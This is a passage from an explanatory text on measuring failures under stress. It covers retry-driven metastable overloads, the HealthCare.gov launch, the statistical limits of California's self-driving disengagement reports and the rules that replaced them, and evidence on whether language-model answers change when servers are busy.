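Brooker then changed the simulation so that users sent a request again if the answer took longer than 15 milliseconds. In the open-loop simulation, more than 1 percent of requests were already taking over 25 milliseconds. Each repeat added work and lengthened the queue, which caused more repeats, until the queue was growing without limit. An engineer who chose the 15-millisecond limit from the closed-loop results would have caused this collapse, even though the limit seems cautious at more than 15 times that test's 99th percentile.

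*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failures" for overloads that sustain themselves. An ordinary overload ends when the extra traffic goes away. In a metastable failure, a shock such as a burst of traffic reduces the amount of work a system completes, and that amount stays low after the shock has passed (Haeberlen, *Modeling Metastability*, 2025).

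Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault is gone. For example, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 900. Its users' software gives up on a request after one second and retries up to three times. One day the service stops for ten seconds, and thousands of requests pile up. When it restarts, it handles them in order of arrival, so every answer comes too late and the software sends each request four times. The service now receives 3,600 requests a second and the queue keeps growing, although the number of users has not changed. The servers are working at full speed on requests that the users' software has already abandoned.

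For the service to recover, new requests have to fall below 250 a second, because 250 requests sent four times each add up to its capacity of 1,000. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system stable when its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload by itself, and vulnerable when it can handle its load only as long as no such overload occurs. The service in the example is stable below 250 new requests a second and vulnerable from 250 to 1,000.

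Companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because they are much cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90 percent of the requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

Ordinary load tests can easily miss this kind of failure. In the retry example, the service would pass a test at 900 requests a second if nothing broke, and it would recover from a ten-second outage at 200 requests a second. The failure appears only when testers combine the high load with the outage and let their simulated users retry as real ones do. Huang and colleagues found in their own experiments that the result also depends on the size and length of the shock.

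The researchers looked for metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports and describe 22 cases from 11 organisations, including one at Twitter, where some of them worked. At least four of 15 major outages at AWS over a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. The outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55 percent of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by turning requests away.

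These figures do not show what share of all software failures are metastable, because the researchers searched for this one pattern among incidents serious enough to have a public report. The reports often lacked detail, and the researchers marked some cases as only plausible. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger, because they also reproduced metastable failures in three example applications. Brooker (2021), reviewing the paper by Bronson and colleagues, considers it important but objects that it overstates how new the idea is, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems.

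No team can test every combination of load and fault, so *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and imitation services to predict the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable.

### The launch of HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov opened in October 2013 with its load tests unfinished. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, independent reviewers had warned the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, of weaknesses in the plans for computing capacity in December 2012 and again in June 2013. CMS never tested the system end to end before the launch. Its staff told GAO that they had run out of time, partly because the agency was still deciding in mid-2013 what the site should do.

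The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reconstructed the final week. On 26 September, CMS officials ran a limited performance test and found that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. They immediately asked the company that supplied the computers to double the capacity within 72 hours. The supplier rented planes to bring in equipment meant for other customers. On 27 September, a CMS official wrote in an email quoted by NDTV that tests had not got past 500 people filling in applications at once. By 29 September, testers found that capacity had risen substantially, and a CMS official told the head of the agency that it was no longer a critical problem.

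Officials expected about 60,000 simultaneous users, according to a statement in the House Oversight Committee's release, and 250,000 came. The day before, one test environment had handled 1,100 users, less than 2 percent of the expected number and less than half a percent of the actual one, though the live site may have had more capacity. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to choose an insurance plan on the first day.

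The login system failed first. It received much more traffic than its developers had planned for, because every visitor had to go through it. The developers had expected visitors to be able to look at insurance plans without an account, using a tool that CMS had postponed. A full test with realistic visitors could have revealed the misunderstanding by sending them all through login.

The official inquiries do not support the claim by the government's chief technology officer that heavy traffic caused HealthCare.gov's bugs ("Take away the volume and it works"). GAO reports that an assessment in September 2013 had found 45 critical and 324 serious errors in the code. CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013) describes hundreds of software fixes as well as new hardware. When one part of a system fails early under load, the parts that come after it may go untested. A CMS official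 told the inspector general that the main insurance system was a bigger problem than the login, but that engineers could not see how bad its code was until they had fixed the login.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that some staff and contractors thought the law required the site to open on 1 October, but it only required insurance cover to begin by 1 January 2014. CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay. Testers had found the low capacity and managers opened the site anyway, so this failure was not hidden in the way that coordinated omission hides one. But because of the missing tests, managers had no reliable estimate of how much load the whole system could take, or which part would fail first.

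### Slow answers and wrong answers

A web server that stalls for 5 seconds still sends the right page, but a similar delay in an AI system can become a failure when something else depends on the answer arriving in time. An agent's tool call may time out, or a driverless taxi may have to wait in a queue for remote help. Engineers can count these failures in an open-loop test by setting a time limit and treating every later answer as a failure. The exact factors from these experiments may not carry over, because servers for language models usually process many requests together, and the simple formula is only a rough guide to how their delays grow.

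None of these load tests measured the quality of a decision. A load generator normally checks that an answer arrived, and perhaps that it has the right format. If a busy service gave its model less time for each question, the answers could get worse while the response times and error counts stayed the same. To detect that, testers would have to send the same questions at several levels of load and grade the answers.

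## What autonomous-vehicle disengagement reports can and cannot show

Load testers can set and record the load exactly, but companies that test self-driving cars on public roads choose only the streets and hours, not the rain, roadworks or crowds their cars meet. From 2014, California required these companies to report every disengagement, which occurs when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or because the test driver takes over. Reporters and campaigners often divide each company's miles by its disengagements and compare the results. The comparison depends heavily on where each company drives and what it counts as a disengagement, and the reports contain too little information to correct for either.

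### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies to report a disengagement if the technology had detected a failure, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars with nobody at the wheel, companies had to report a disengagement if safety required someone to deactivate the technology. The test driver had to decide quickly whether to take over, and the company, which reported its own disengagements, decided later whether safety had required it.

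Once a year, each company sent a list of its disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the testing permits. Each entry gave the date, the vehicle, who or what ended autonomous mode, and the type of location, such as a freeway, a street or a car park, but had no field for the time of day. Companies also had to describe the cause in plain language, including any part played by weather, traffic or construction.

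The only mileage figure companies had to report was each vehicle's monthly total in autonomous mode, without a breakdown by weather, hour, traffic or type of road. Readers therefore cannot calculate a failure rate in rain, because the reports contain at best the number of disengagements in rain, not the number of miles driven in it. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of the filings for September 2014 to November 2015, describes this mismatch between detailed disengagements and aggregated miles.

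Without mileage for each type of road, the share of disengagements on streets cannot show whether streets are harder for the cars than other roads. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, examined the 2022 and 2023 reports. In 2022, about 60 percent of the disengagements with a recorded location happened on streets. If streets also made up 60 percent of the miles, the rate of disengagements per mile was the same on streets as elsewhere. If streets made up 10 percent of the miles, their rate was 13.5 times the rate elsewhere, and if they made up 90 percent, it was one-sixth.

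In 2023, only 24 percent of disengagements happened on streets. The cars may have improved on streets or spent less time there. The mix of companies also changed, with Apple's share of all reports falling from 73 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in 2023.

Comparing wet months with dry ones may not show how rain affects disengagements, even though the reports give mileage by month. A company that keeps its cars in the garage when it rains adds no rainy miles to a wet month, and its routes and software may also change from month to month.

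### One system on two mixes of roads

Suppose two companies use identical cars, which disengage once per 10,000 miles on highways and 20 times per 10,000 miles in cities. Company A does 90 percent of its driving on highways, and company B does 10 percent.

| Per 10,000 miles driven | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| City miles | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Highway disengagements | 0.9 | 0.1 |
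| City disengagements | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| All disengagements | 2.9 | 18.1 |

Company B's system appears six times worse than Company A's. Even if B's engineers halved its failure rate on both kinds of road, B would report 9.05 disengagements per 10,000 miles, about three times A's rate. A company could also seem to improve without changing its software. If it increased the highway share of its driving from 50 to 90 percent, its reported rate would fall from 10.5 to 2.9 disengagements per 10,000 miles.

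A reader cannot recover the two rates from the figure of 2.9 alone, because a car that disengages 2.9 times per 10,000 miles on every road would produce the same figure. If the miles were split by road type, the reader could calculate each rate by dividing disengagements by miles.

The mix of roads can distort a comparison only up to a point. If two companies have the same failure rate on each kind of road, their overall rates can differ by at most a factor of 20 in this example, which is the ratio between the failure rates on the hardest and easiest roads. A larger gap must also have some other cause, such as better software or a different way of counting.

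### Choosing easy roads and choosing hard ones

Companies can make their figures look better by driving where little goes wrong. Drivers generally intervene less often on highways and in less populated areas than in congested cities, according to Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication. But a company that wants to find faults quickly has good reason to drive where more goes wrong. In the example, its engineers get 20 disengagements to study from 10,000 city miles, compared with one from the same distance on highways.

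In 2019, Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, among steep hills and cable cars, while its rival Waymo also tested in suburbs and on freeways. Waymo reported 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise reported 12,221. If San Francisco was the harder place to drive, Cruise's system may well have been as good as Waymo's or better. The reports cannot show which system was better, because they do not give either company's mileage by type of road, and the companies may have counted disengagements differently.

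Drivers can also select conditions within a single trip. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagements makes test drivers reluctant to switch the automation on at difficult moments. A driver who handles a busy junction by hand keeps a likely disengagement out of the report, along with the short distance driven there. Aurora drove 39,729 test miles in 2019, but only 13,429 of them in autonomous mode. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may also intervene less as they come to trust a car, so the disengagement rate can fall even if the system stays the same.

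Companies did not have to report tests on private tracks, in simulation or in other states. They also did not have to report disengagements on trips under a deployment permit, which allows a company to operate beyond testing. Honda and Volkswagen held California testing permits in 2016 but drove no autonomous miles on the state's public roads, choosing private courses or other states instead. In 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip with no disengagements. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a true rate as high as about one disengagement every four miles.

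### The 2016 filings and what companies counted

Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, compared filings from nine companies that reported a total of 2,578 disengagements for 2016. Waymo drove 635,868 miles, more than 95 percent of the total, and reported 124 disengagements, or 0.2 per 1,000 miles. Bosch drove 983 miles in three vehicles and reported more than 1,400, or 1,467 per 1,000 miles. The combined rate for all nine companies, about four per 1,000 miles, is not close to either company's rate, since it is 20 times Waymo's and less than a three-hundredth of Bosch's.

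Waymo's and Bosch's disengagement rates differed by a factor of more than 7,000, which no plausible mix of roads would explain. Part of the gap came from how the companies counted disengagements. Waymo acknowledged that its drivers took over many thousands of times a year. After a takeover, it simulated what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, and reported a disengagement only if the car would have done something unsafe. If Waymo had reported, say, 5,000 takeovers instead of 124, its rate would have been 40 times as high.

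Waymo's method had some basis in the rule, which required a report only when the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. A company that counted every time a driver took the wheel out of caution would have reported more than the rule required. But the method depends on the simulator correctly predicting what the car, and everyone around it, would have done next. Waymo also calculated that nine of its disengagements in 2016 would otherwise have ended with the car hitting something, down from 13 in 2015, when its cars drove about two-thirds as far. These figures come closer to measuring danger than the total number of disengagements does, but they are so small that chance could account for much of the drop.

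Companies also used their permits for different purposes. Bryant Walker-Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told Harris that few miles and many disengagements suggest that engineers borrowed a car to collect data for one project. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, nearly all from four cars over one long weekend, possibly during filming of a promotional video. Like the 2,000 test runs on a single day in the earlier example, those disengagements are far from independent and are weak evidence about an ordinary week.

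Cruise's disengagement rate appeared to fall from over 500 per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under three in September 2016. Its cars drove fewer than five miles in June 2015, so that month's rate may rest on only three or four disengagements. By September 2016 they were driving over 2,000 miles a month, which makes the later rate much less noisy. But because the first rate comes from so few miles, the trend is weak evidence of how fast the cars improved.

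### What the descriptions reveal about causes

Analysts have had more success classifying disengagements than calculating rates. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, started with 159,840 disengagements over 3.7 million miles between September 2014 and November 2018. They had to drop about 147,000 because two companies had described every driver takeover only as "operator takeover". They also removed planned tests, unclear cases and disengagements outside the conditions a car was designed for. That left 5,731, less than 4 percent of the original number.

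Planning errors, such as a badly chosen manoeuvre, caused 35 percent of the remaining disengagements. Software and hardware faults caused 26 percent, and perception errors 21 percent. Factors outside the car, including weather, construction, blocked lanes and other road users, accounted for 12 percent. Excluding cases outside a car's intended conditions is reasonable for a study of how the technology fails within them, but it also excludes some of the conditions that put the car under stress.

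Boggs and colleagues found that disengagements started by the system rather than the driver were more likely on streets and roads. This is evidence about who ends autonomous mode in different places, but it does not give the number of failures per mile of street. To calculate that, the researchers would have needed mileage by road type.

Khan and colleagues read every distinct description in the 2022 and 2023 disengagement reports, sorted them by cause, and counted how many reports used each one. Companies filed 8,216 reports in 2022 with only 238 different descriptions, and 6,562 in 2023 with 304. Across both years, 24 percent of the reports with a known cause involved a wrong prediction of what something on the road would do, and 21 percent involved planning. Drivers started 89 percent of the disengagements in 2022 and 84 percent in 2023. They often did so out of caution, since they had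 instructions to take over if in doubt.

The share of reports attributed to planning fell from 30 to 9 percent between the two years, while the share attributed to prediction rose from 19 to 30 percent. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including changes in which companies were testing, how much and where they drove, their software and how they described events. The ranking of causes also depends on whether an analyst counts reports or distinct descriptions. Control errors, such as poor steering or braking, appeared in 17 percent of the 2023 reports but 28 percent of the distinct descriptions, because Bosch described them in many different ways.

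Khan and colleagues left weather out of their list of causes because no description in nearly 15,000 reports from 2022 and 2023 clearly indicated it. Earlier filings did mention it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* quotes "adverse weather conditions" from Waymo's 2019 report and "too big rain" from a report by Nullmax, and notes that Mercedes-Benz reported sun glare. Perhaps the cars could handle rain by 2022, or perhaps they seldom drove in it. Companies may also have reported a sensor failure without mentioning the rain that caused it. Without a record of miles driven in rain, the lack of weather-related disengagements is not evidence that the cars were safe in bad weather.

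The standard fields also included a date but no hour, so an analyst could not separate rush hour from midnight for either disengagements or miles driven. Maps can supply some of the missing context. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, combined cleaned-up reports from 2014 to 2019 with public data on roads and land use. Such data describe the roads but not how far the cars drove on each one.

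### Critics, the regulator and the latest figures

The companies with the best figures were among the strongest critics of the reports. After Waymo reported better figures than Cruise for 2019, it posted that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system and did not distinguish that system from others. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and suggested that experts review large amounts of raw video instead. Urmson argued that the quality of the miles mattered more than the disengagement rate.

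Companies have an interest in avoiding an unfavourable public number, but independent critics raised similar problems. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive wanted policymakers to specify when a driver should take over and to require fuller descriptions of what the car did. Jim McPherson, an autonomous-vehicle lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous. The rules already required companies to explain the circumstances of each disengagement, and he thought they were not doing so adequately. Better descriptions would have helped analysts understand individual failures but would not have supplied the missing mileage.

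In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the DMV describes disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". According to its figures, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, twice as many as in the previous 12 months.

Campaigners compared the companies anyway. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* used the 2025 data to criticise Nuro, which supplies self-driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis. The group was also opposing an Uber-backed ballot measure that it said would limit Uber's liability.

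| Company, 2025 | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Random noise does not explain these gaps. If disengagements were independent, the 95 percent interval for Zoox would be about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, entirely above Waymo's interval of about 17,000 to 22,000. But the mix of roads could account for that gap, since Zoox's figure is only about three times Waymo's and road mix alone makes a sixfold difference in the invented example. Zoox's figure is 94 times Nuro's, which is more than the example's road mix could produce, so the software, the drivers or the counting probably differed too.

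Nuro's figure had been 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024, so its disengagement rate roughly tripled in a year. That could mean its system got worse, or that the company moved to harder streets to prepare for the robotaxi service. A regulator would want to respond very differently in each case, but the reported totals would be the same.

### The rules that replaced disengagement reports

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The old rule covered only failures and takeovers that safety required, but companies had interpreted it in different ways. Companies had opposed a plan to expand disengagement reporting, and the department agreed to replace it. The DMV released new rules for comment on 25 April 2025, revised them twice, and adopted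 them on 28 April 2026.

A company testing with a driver must now report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including one that only degrades its performance. Companies must report these failures whatever their simulations predict would have happened, so they can no longer use a simulator to decide which ones to report, as Waymo did.

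Each report must include the time of day and the coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres). It must also give the causes, using a list that includes weather, construction, and road surface or traffic conditions. With the time and place, an analyst can look up whether it was dark or raining and what kind of road the car was on.

The company still has to judge what counts as a malfunction. If a car misjudges a cyclist and the driver brakes, one company might report a system failure and another might call it a precaution. Drivers started most of the old disengagements, often out of caution, so the new counts will probably be lower even if the cars have not improved. Combining the two series into a single trend would therefore be misleading.

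Some of the other new measures depend less on judgement. On roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour, companies must report when a test car in autonomous mode brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. Sensors can measure this without anyone deciding whether the braking was necessary, but the rule excludes slower streets. Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it, and whether others from the same company are stuck within 50 metres. This should make it easier to spot shared failures, such as the stranding of robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut.

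Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies with deployment permits now report their mileage and certain failures every quarter, covering driving that the old disengagement reports left out.

The new rules do not fix the mileage problem. The California DMV's *Vehicle Miles Traveled Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for permit, vehicle, period and miles, but none for weather, hour, traffic or type of road. Analysts will know much more about where and when the cars fail, but without the miles driven in each condition, they still won't be able to calculate a failure rate for rain or for city streets.

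Companies could probably supply the missing figures. A company that can locate each failure to within 11 metres can also work out how far its cars drove on each type of road and at each hour. The DMV already asks for similar information about self-driving trucks. Their makers may count some test miles from other states towards a Californian permit, but only if the conditions, including road type, speed and environment, are the same or comparable.

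Separating highway disengagements from those on city streets would still hide some stressed conditions, such as construction zones. In November 2026, the California DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways, as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

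In the invented example, the car disengages once per 10,000 highway miles. Suppose construction zones make up 1 percent of those miles and the car disengages once every 200 miles in them. Construction zones would then account for half of its highway disengagements. A company whose test routes avoided construction zones would report a highway rate about half as high, and readers could not tell why, even if the report listed highway mileage separately.

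## Whether language models answer differently when servers are busy

People who use chatbots often suspect that the answers get worse at busy times of day. Testers can check this by sending a model the same question at three in the morning and at three in the afternoon. There is good evidence that answers arrive later and change when servers are busy, but so far only weak evidence that they get worse on average.

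### Answers that arrive too late

*Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a load test in which a language model had to make decisions before a deadline, either answering quickly or writing out its reasoning first. With eight requests running at once, about 79 percent of the answers with reasoning were valid and on time. With 56 at once, only 1.4 percent were. One answer hit a length limit, but no others were invalid, refused or lost, so the other failures were all late answers. The quick answers always met the deadline, although their average wait rose from 2.6 to 14 seconds.

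At the higher load, the final decisions were about as good as those of the fallback, which took over when the model didn't answer in time. Someone who looked only at the decisions could easily conclude that the model had become less intelligent.

Public services have busy hours too. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings, Universal Time, and lower overnight and at weekends. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found a low point between 6 and 8 a.m. and a peak between 3 and 4 p.m. But time of day is only a rough guide to load, because a company can add servers or send requests to another region.

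### How other people's requests change an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. The same question should then always get the same answer, but in practice the answer often varies, partly because the server is working on other people's requests at the same time.

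Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are most efficient when they handle many requests together. The server therefore groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them at once. Batches get larger when traffic is heavy because more requests are waiting.

To calculate the probabilities, the GPU adds up long lists of numbers. It splits each list into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. How it splits a list can depend on how many requests are in the batch and how long they are. The split changes the order of addition, which can affect the total because the GPU rounds its results along the way.

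*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 can represent 1 and roughly 1.0078, but nothing in between. Suppose a GPU adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and so does the sum after adding 0.0027.

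Errors of this size matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In another example from Yuan and colleagues, a model was choosing between "know" and "have". In one run "know" led 49.75 percent to 43.91 percent, and in another "have" led 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a single different word can change the rest of the answer.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions in batches with up to 15 others. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. A model that is nearly certain of each token is therefore less likely to change its answer. The shifts also matter at higher temperatures, where the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

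In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, with the temperature set to zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then wrote that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, in 992 responses and in New York City in eight.

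Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, kept the batch size fixed and changed only the other requests in the batch. They ran each question ten times and compared the answers in pairs, using five models and three types of GPU. With ordinary batching, only 52.59 percent of the pairs were identical. They also ran one model split across two GPUs, where agreement fell as the batch grew:

| Other requests in the batch | Identical pairs of answers |
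|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 72.4% |
| 3 | 43.6% |
| 7 | 21.8% |

A pair counted as different if even one token differed, so many of the differences may have been trivial. But two of 188 requests that asked a model to call a software function produced a different call when the batch changed, which may lead an agent to take a different action.

Variation between answers does not prove that a server is busy. Qi and colleagues got different answers on repeated runs even with only one request in the batch, until they switched off one component of the GPU software.

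Engineers can prevent batch effects by forcing the GPU to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this took more than twice as long as standard software. Their own method, which fixes the shape of the batch instead, took 0.5 to 6.9 percent longer on average, depending on the software. But it guarantees identical answers only if the batch size stays the same, so a server that uses larger batches at busy times could still give different answers.

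### Changed answers are not worse on average

When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding errors can change which one the model outputs, but they don't tend to favour the wrong one. In the Feynman example, both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. At temperature zero, its score had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by as much as 9,000 tokens. The set-ups differed in the type and number of GPUs as well as in batch size, so load could account for only part of this. The scores below all come from one type of GPU:

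| | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem, 2 GPUs | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| One answer per problem, 4 GPUs | 43.3% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Average of 64 runs, 2 GPUs | 54.7% | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| Average of 64 runs, 4 GPUs | 54.9% | 55.2% | 55.1% |

On two GPUs, the score fell by 10 points, or just three problems, when the batch grew from 16 to 32, but on four GPUs it rose by 10 points when the batch grew from 8 to 16. A tester who ran only the first comparison might blame the load for the drop. The averages of 64 runs, which used a higher temperature, stay within about one point of each other and show no decline in larger batches.

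The researchers also repeated the single-answer tests with 32-bit numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors, and the model scored 43.3 percent in all six set-ups. Its six scores with the coarser BF16 format average 45.6 percent, so rounding made the scores vary but did not lower them overall.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found a larger difference, of 16.6 percentage points, between scores for the same model on the same school mathematics problems. They were comparing programs for running the model and sent one question at a time, so load did not cause the difference. Much of it came from one program, Ollama, whose default settings penalised the model for repeating itself. When the researchers ran four questions at a time, most scores moved by about half a point or less, some up and some down. They did not test the larger numbers of simultaneous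 requests that a public service handles.

Batch effects are mostly noise, and a tester can average them out over many runs. Repeating a test at temperature zero on an idle server may not help, because the model can give the same answer every time. The score then looks precise, even though it is based on only one of the many answers the model might give in use.

### A claimed daily rhythm in GPT-4o

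*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that answer quality varies with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, gives four statements about batteries and light bulbs, one of which is true. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. They kept the model version and instructions the same throughout and set the temperature to 1. They collected 6,930 answers, with an average score of 0.632.

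Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten answers and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into waves and measures the strength of each. Six waves were statistically significant, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3 percent of the variance and for swings of up to 0.139 on the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers interpret the waves as a daily rhythm that changes over the week, and suggest that it may come from how companies manage busy servers.

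Their own figures suggest that chance could explain nearly all of this variation. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, or a variance of 0.0676. If the answers are independent, averages of ten should have a tenth of that variance, about 0.0068, even if the model performs equally well at all hours. The strengths of the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3 percent of the variance of the actual series, the total is about 0.0069.

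Chance alone would therefore produce almost exactly the variance the researchers found. If a real rhythm had accounted for a fifth of the variance, the total would have been at least 0.008. With about 700 averages, the margin of error on the variance is roughly plus or minus 10 percent, small enough to distinguish 0.008 from 0.0069, but not 0.0069 from 0.0068.

The significance test also makes false peaks likely. It covered about 88 frequencies, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and did not correct for the number of tests. Pure noise would produce about four peaks on average and, if the frequencies were independent, six or more in over a quarter of such studies. The weakest of the six waves accounts for 3 percent of the variance, so four false peaks of that size would seem to explain 12 percent.

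None of the six waves has a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily rhythm that varies over the week can show up as two waves, with periods of 28.0 and 21.0 hours. They found one at 21.0 hours, but the other was at 30.9 hours, a difference they attribute to the method's limited resolution.

Server load would probably leave a different pattern. If scores fell every weekday afternoon and the daily rhythm disappeared at weekends, the analysis would still show a 24-hour wave, nearly three times as high as the waves at neighbouring frequencies. That wave would vanish only if the daily ups and downs cancelled out over the week, for example if scores fell on weekday afternoons and rose on weekend afternoons.

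The study therefore does not establish a daily rhythm, although it does not rule out a small one. A simpler analysis of the same data would be more sensitive. The researchers could choose the likely busy hours in advance, perhaps from published traffic records, and compare the average score in those hours with the average in the other hours. If each group had half the answers, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.006, so the comparison would very probably detect a real gap of 0.02.

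Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that they tested only one question and did not identify a cause. They recommend that researchers spread their tests evenly over at least a full week. This is sensible even without a proven rhythm, because it takes little extra effort and would keep a rhythm from skewing the results.

### Comparisons between days

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and solving puzzles, from 17 to 31 August 2026. Most models took the test every day, but some expensive ones took it less often. Scores changed slightly from day to day, with no steady rise or fall. The changes were enough to alter the rankings, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped places more than once.

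Those two models averaged 73 and 72 percent. Chance alone can move a score of about 70 percent on 100 tasks by 4 or 5 points, so the swaps are not surprising. The researchers ran each task only once a day, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score came from chance or from a real drop in performance that day. Scores for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fluctuated most, but those models took only the 35 text tasks, and chance affects scores more on a shorter test.

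GardenBench ran at 2 a.m. Eastern time every day, so it could not detect differences between times of day. It also counted any answer that took more than five minutes as a failure. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exceeded that limit on 8 percent of tasks. If a busy server slowed the model further, its accuracy score would fall even with equally good answers.

In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) had a team of GPT-4.1 agents search simulated particle-collider data for signs of a new particle, and repeated the search over five days to compare weekdays with a weekend. The agents worked faster at the weekend, but their average results stayed fairly stable. The researchers limited the number of calls an agent could make rather than its time, so slow responses were less likely to make a run fail. Results varied widely between runs with the same set-up,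 so a small difference between days could easily have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's anecdotal remark that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day provides little evidence that models answer differently when servers are busy. An agent with a time limit can fail more often when responses are slow, even if the model's reasoning is no worse.

### What companies say about quality and demand

A company could deliberately lower quality to cope with heavy demand. Tschisgale and Wulff note that it could shorten the user's prompt, send requests to a compressed version of the model, or restrict the model to a smaller vocabulary. Engineers have developed all of these methods to make models faster or cheaper to run, but that does not show that OpenAI used any of them on GPT-4o during the study.

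In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic said that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. The statement is unusually clear, but outsiders cannot easily check it, and it covers only deliberate changes at one company. The same report explains how faults had made Claude's answers worse, including one that sent some requests to the wrong servers.

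Some customers reach a model through a router, a service that passes each request to one of several providers. Of the 200 systems for running language models that Pape and colleagues catalogued, 28 were routers or similar services. A router may retry after an error or fall back on another provider without making this obvious. If it switches providers when its first choice is overloaded, customers could get a different version of the model at the busiest times. Pape and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They advise researchers to record which provider and model handled each request and whether fallbacks were switched on.

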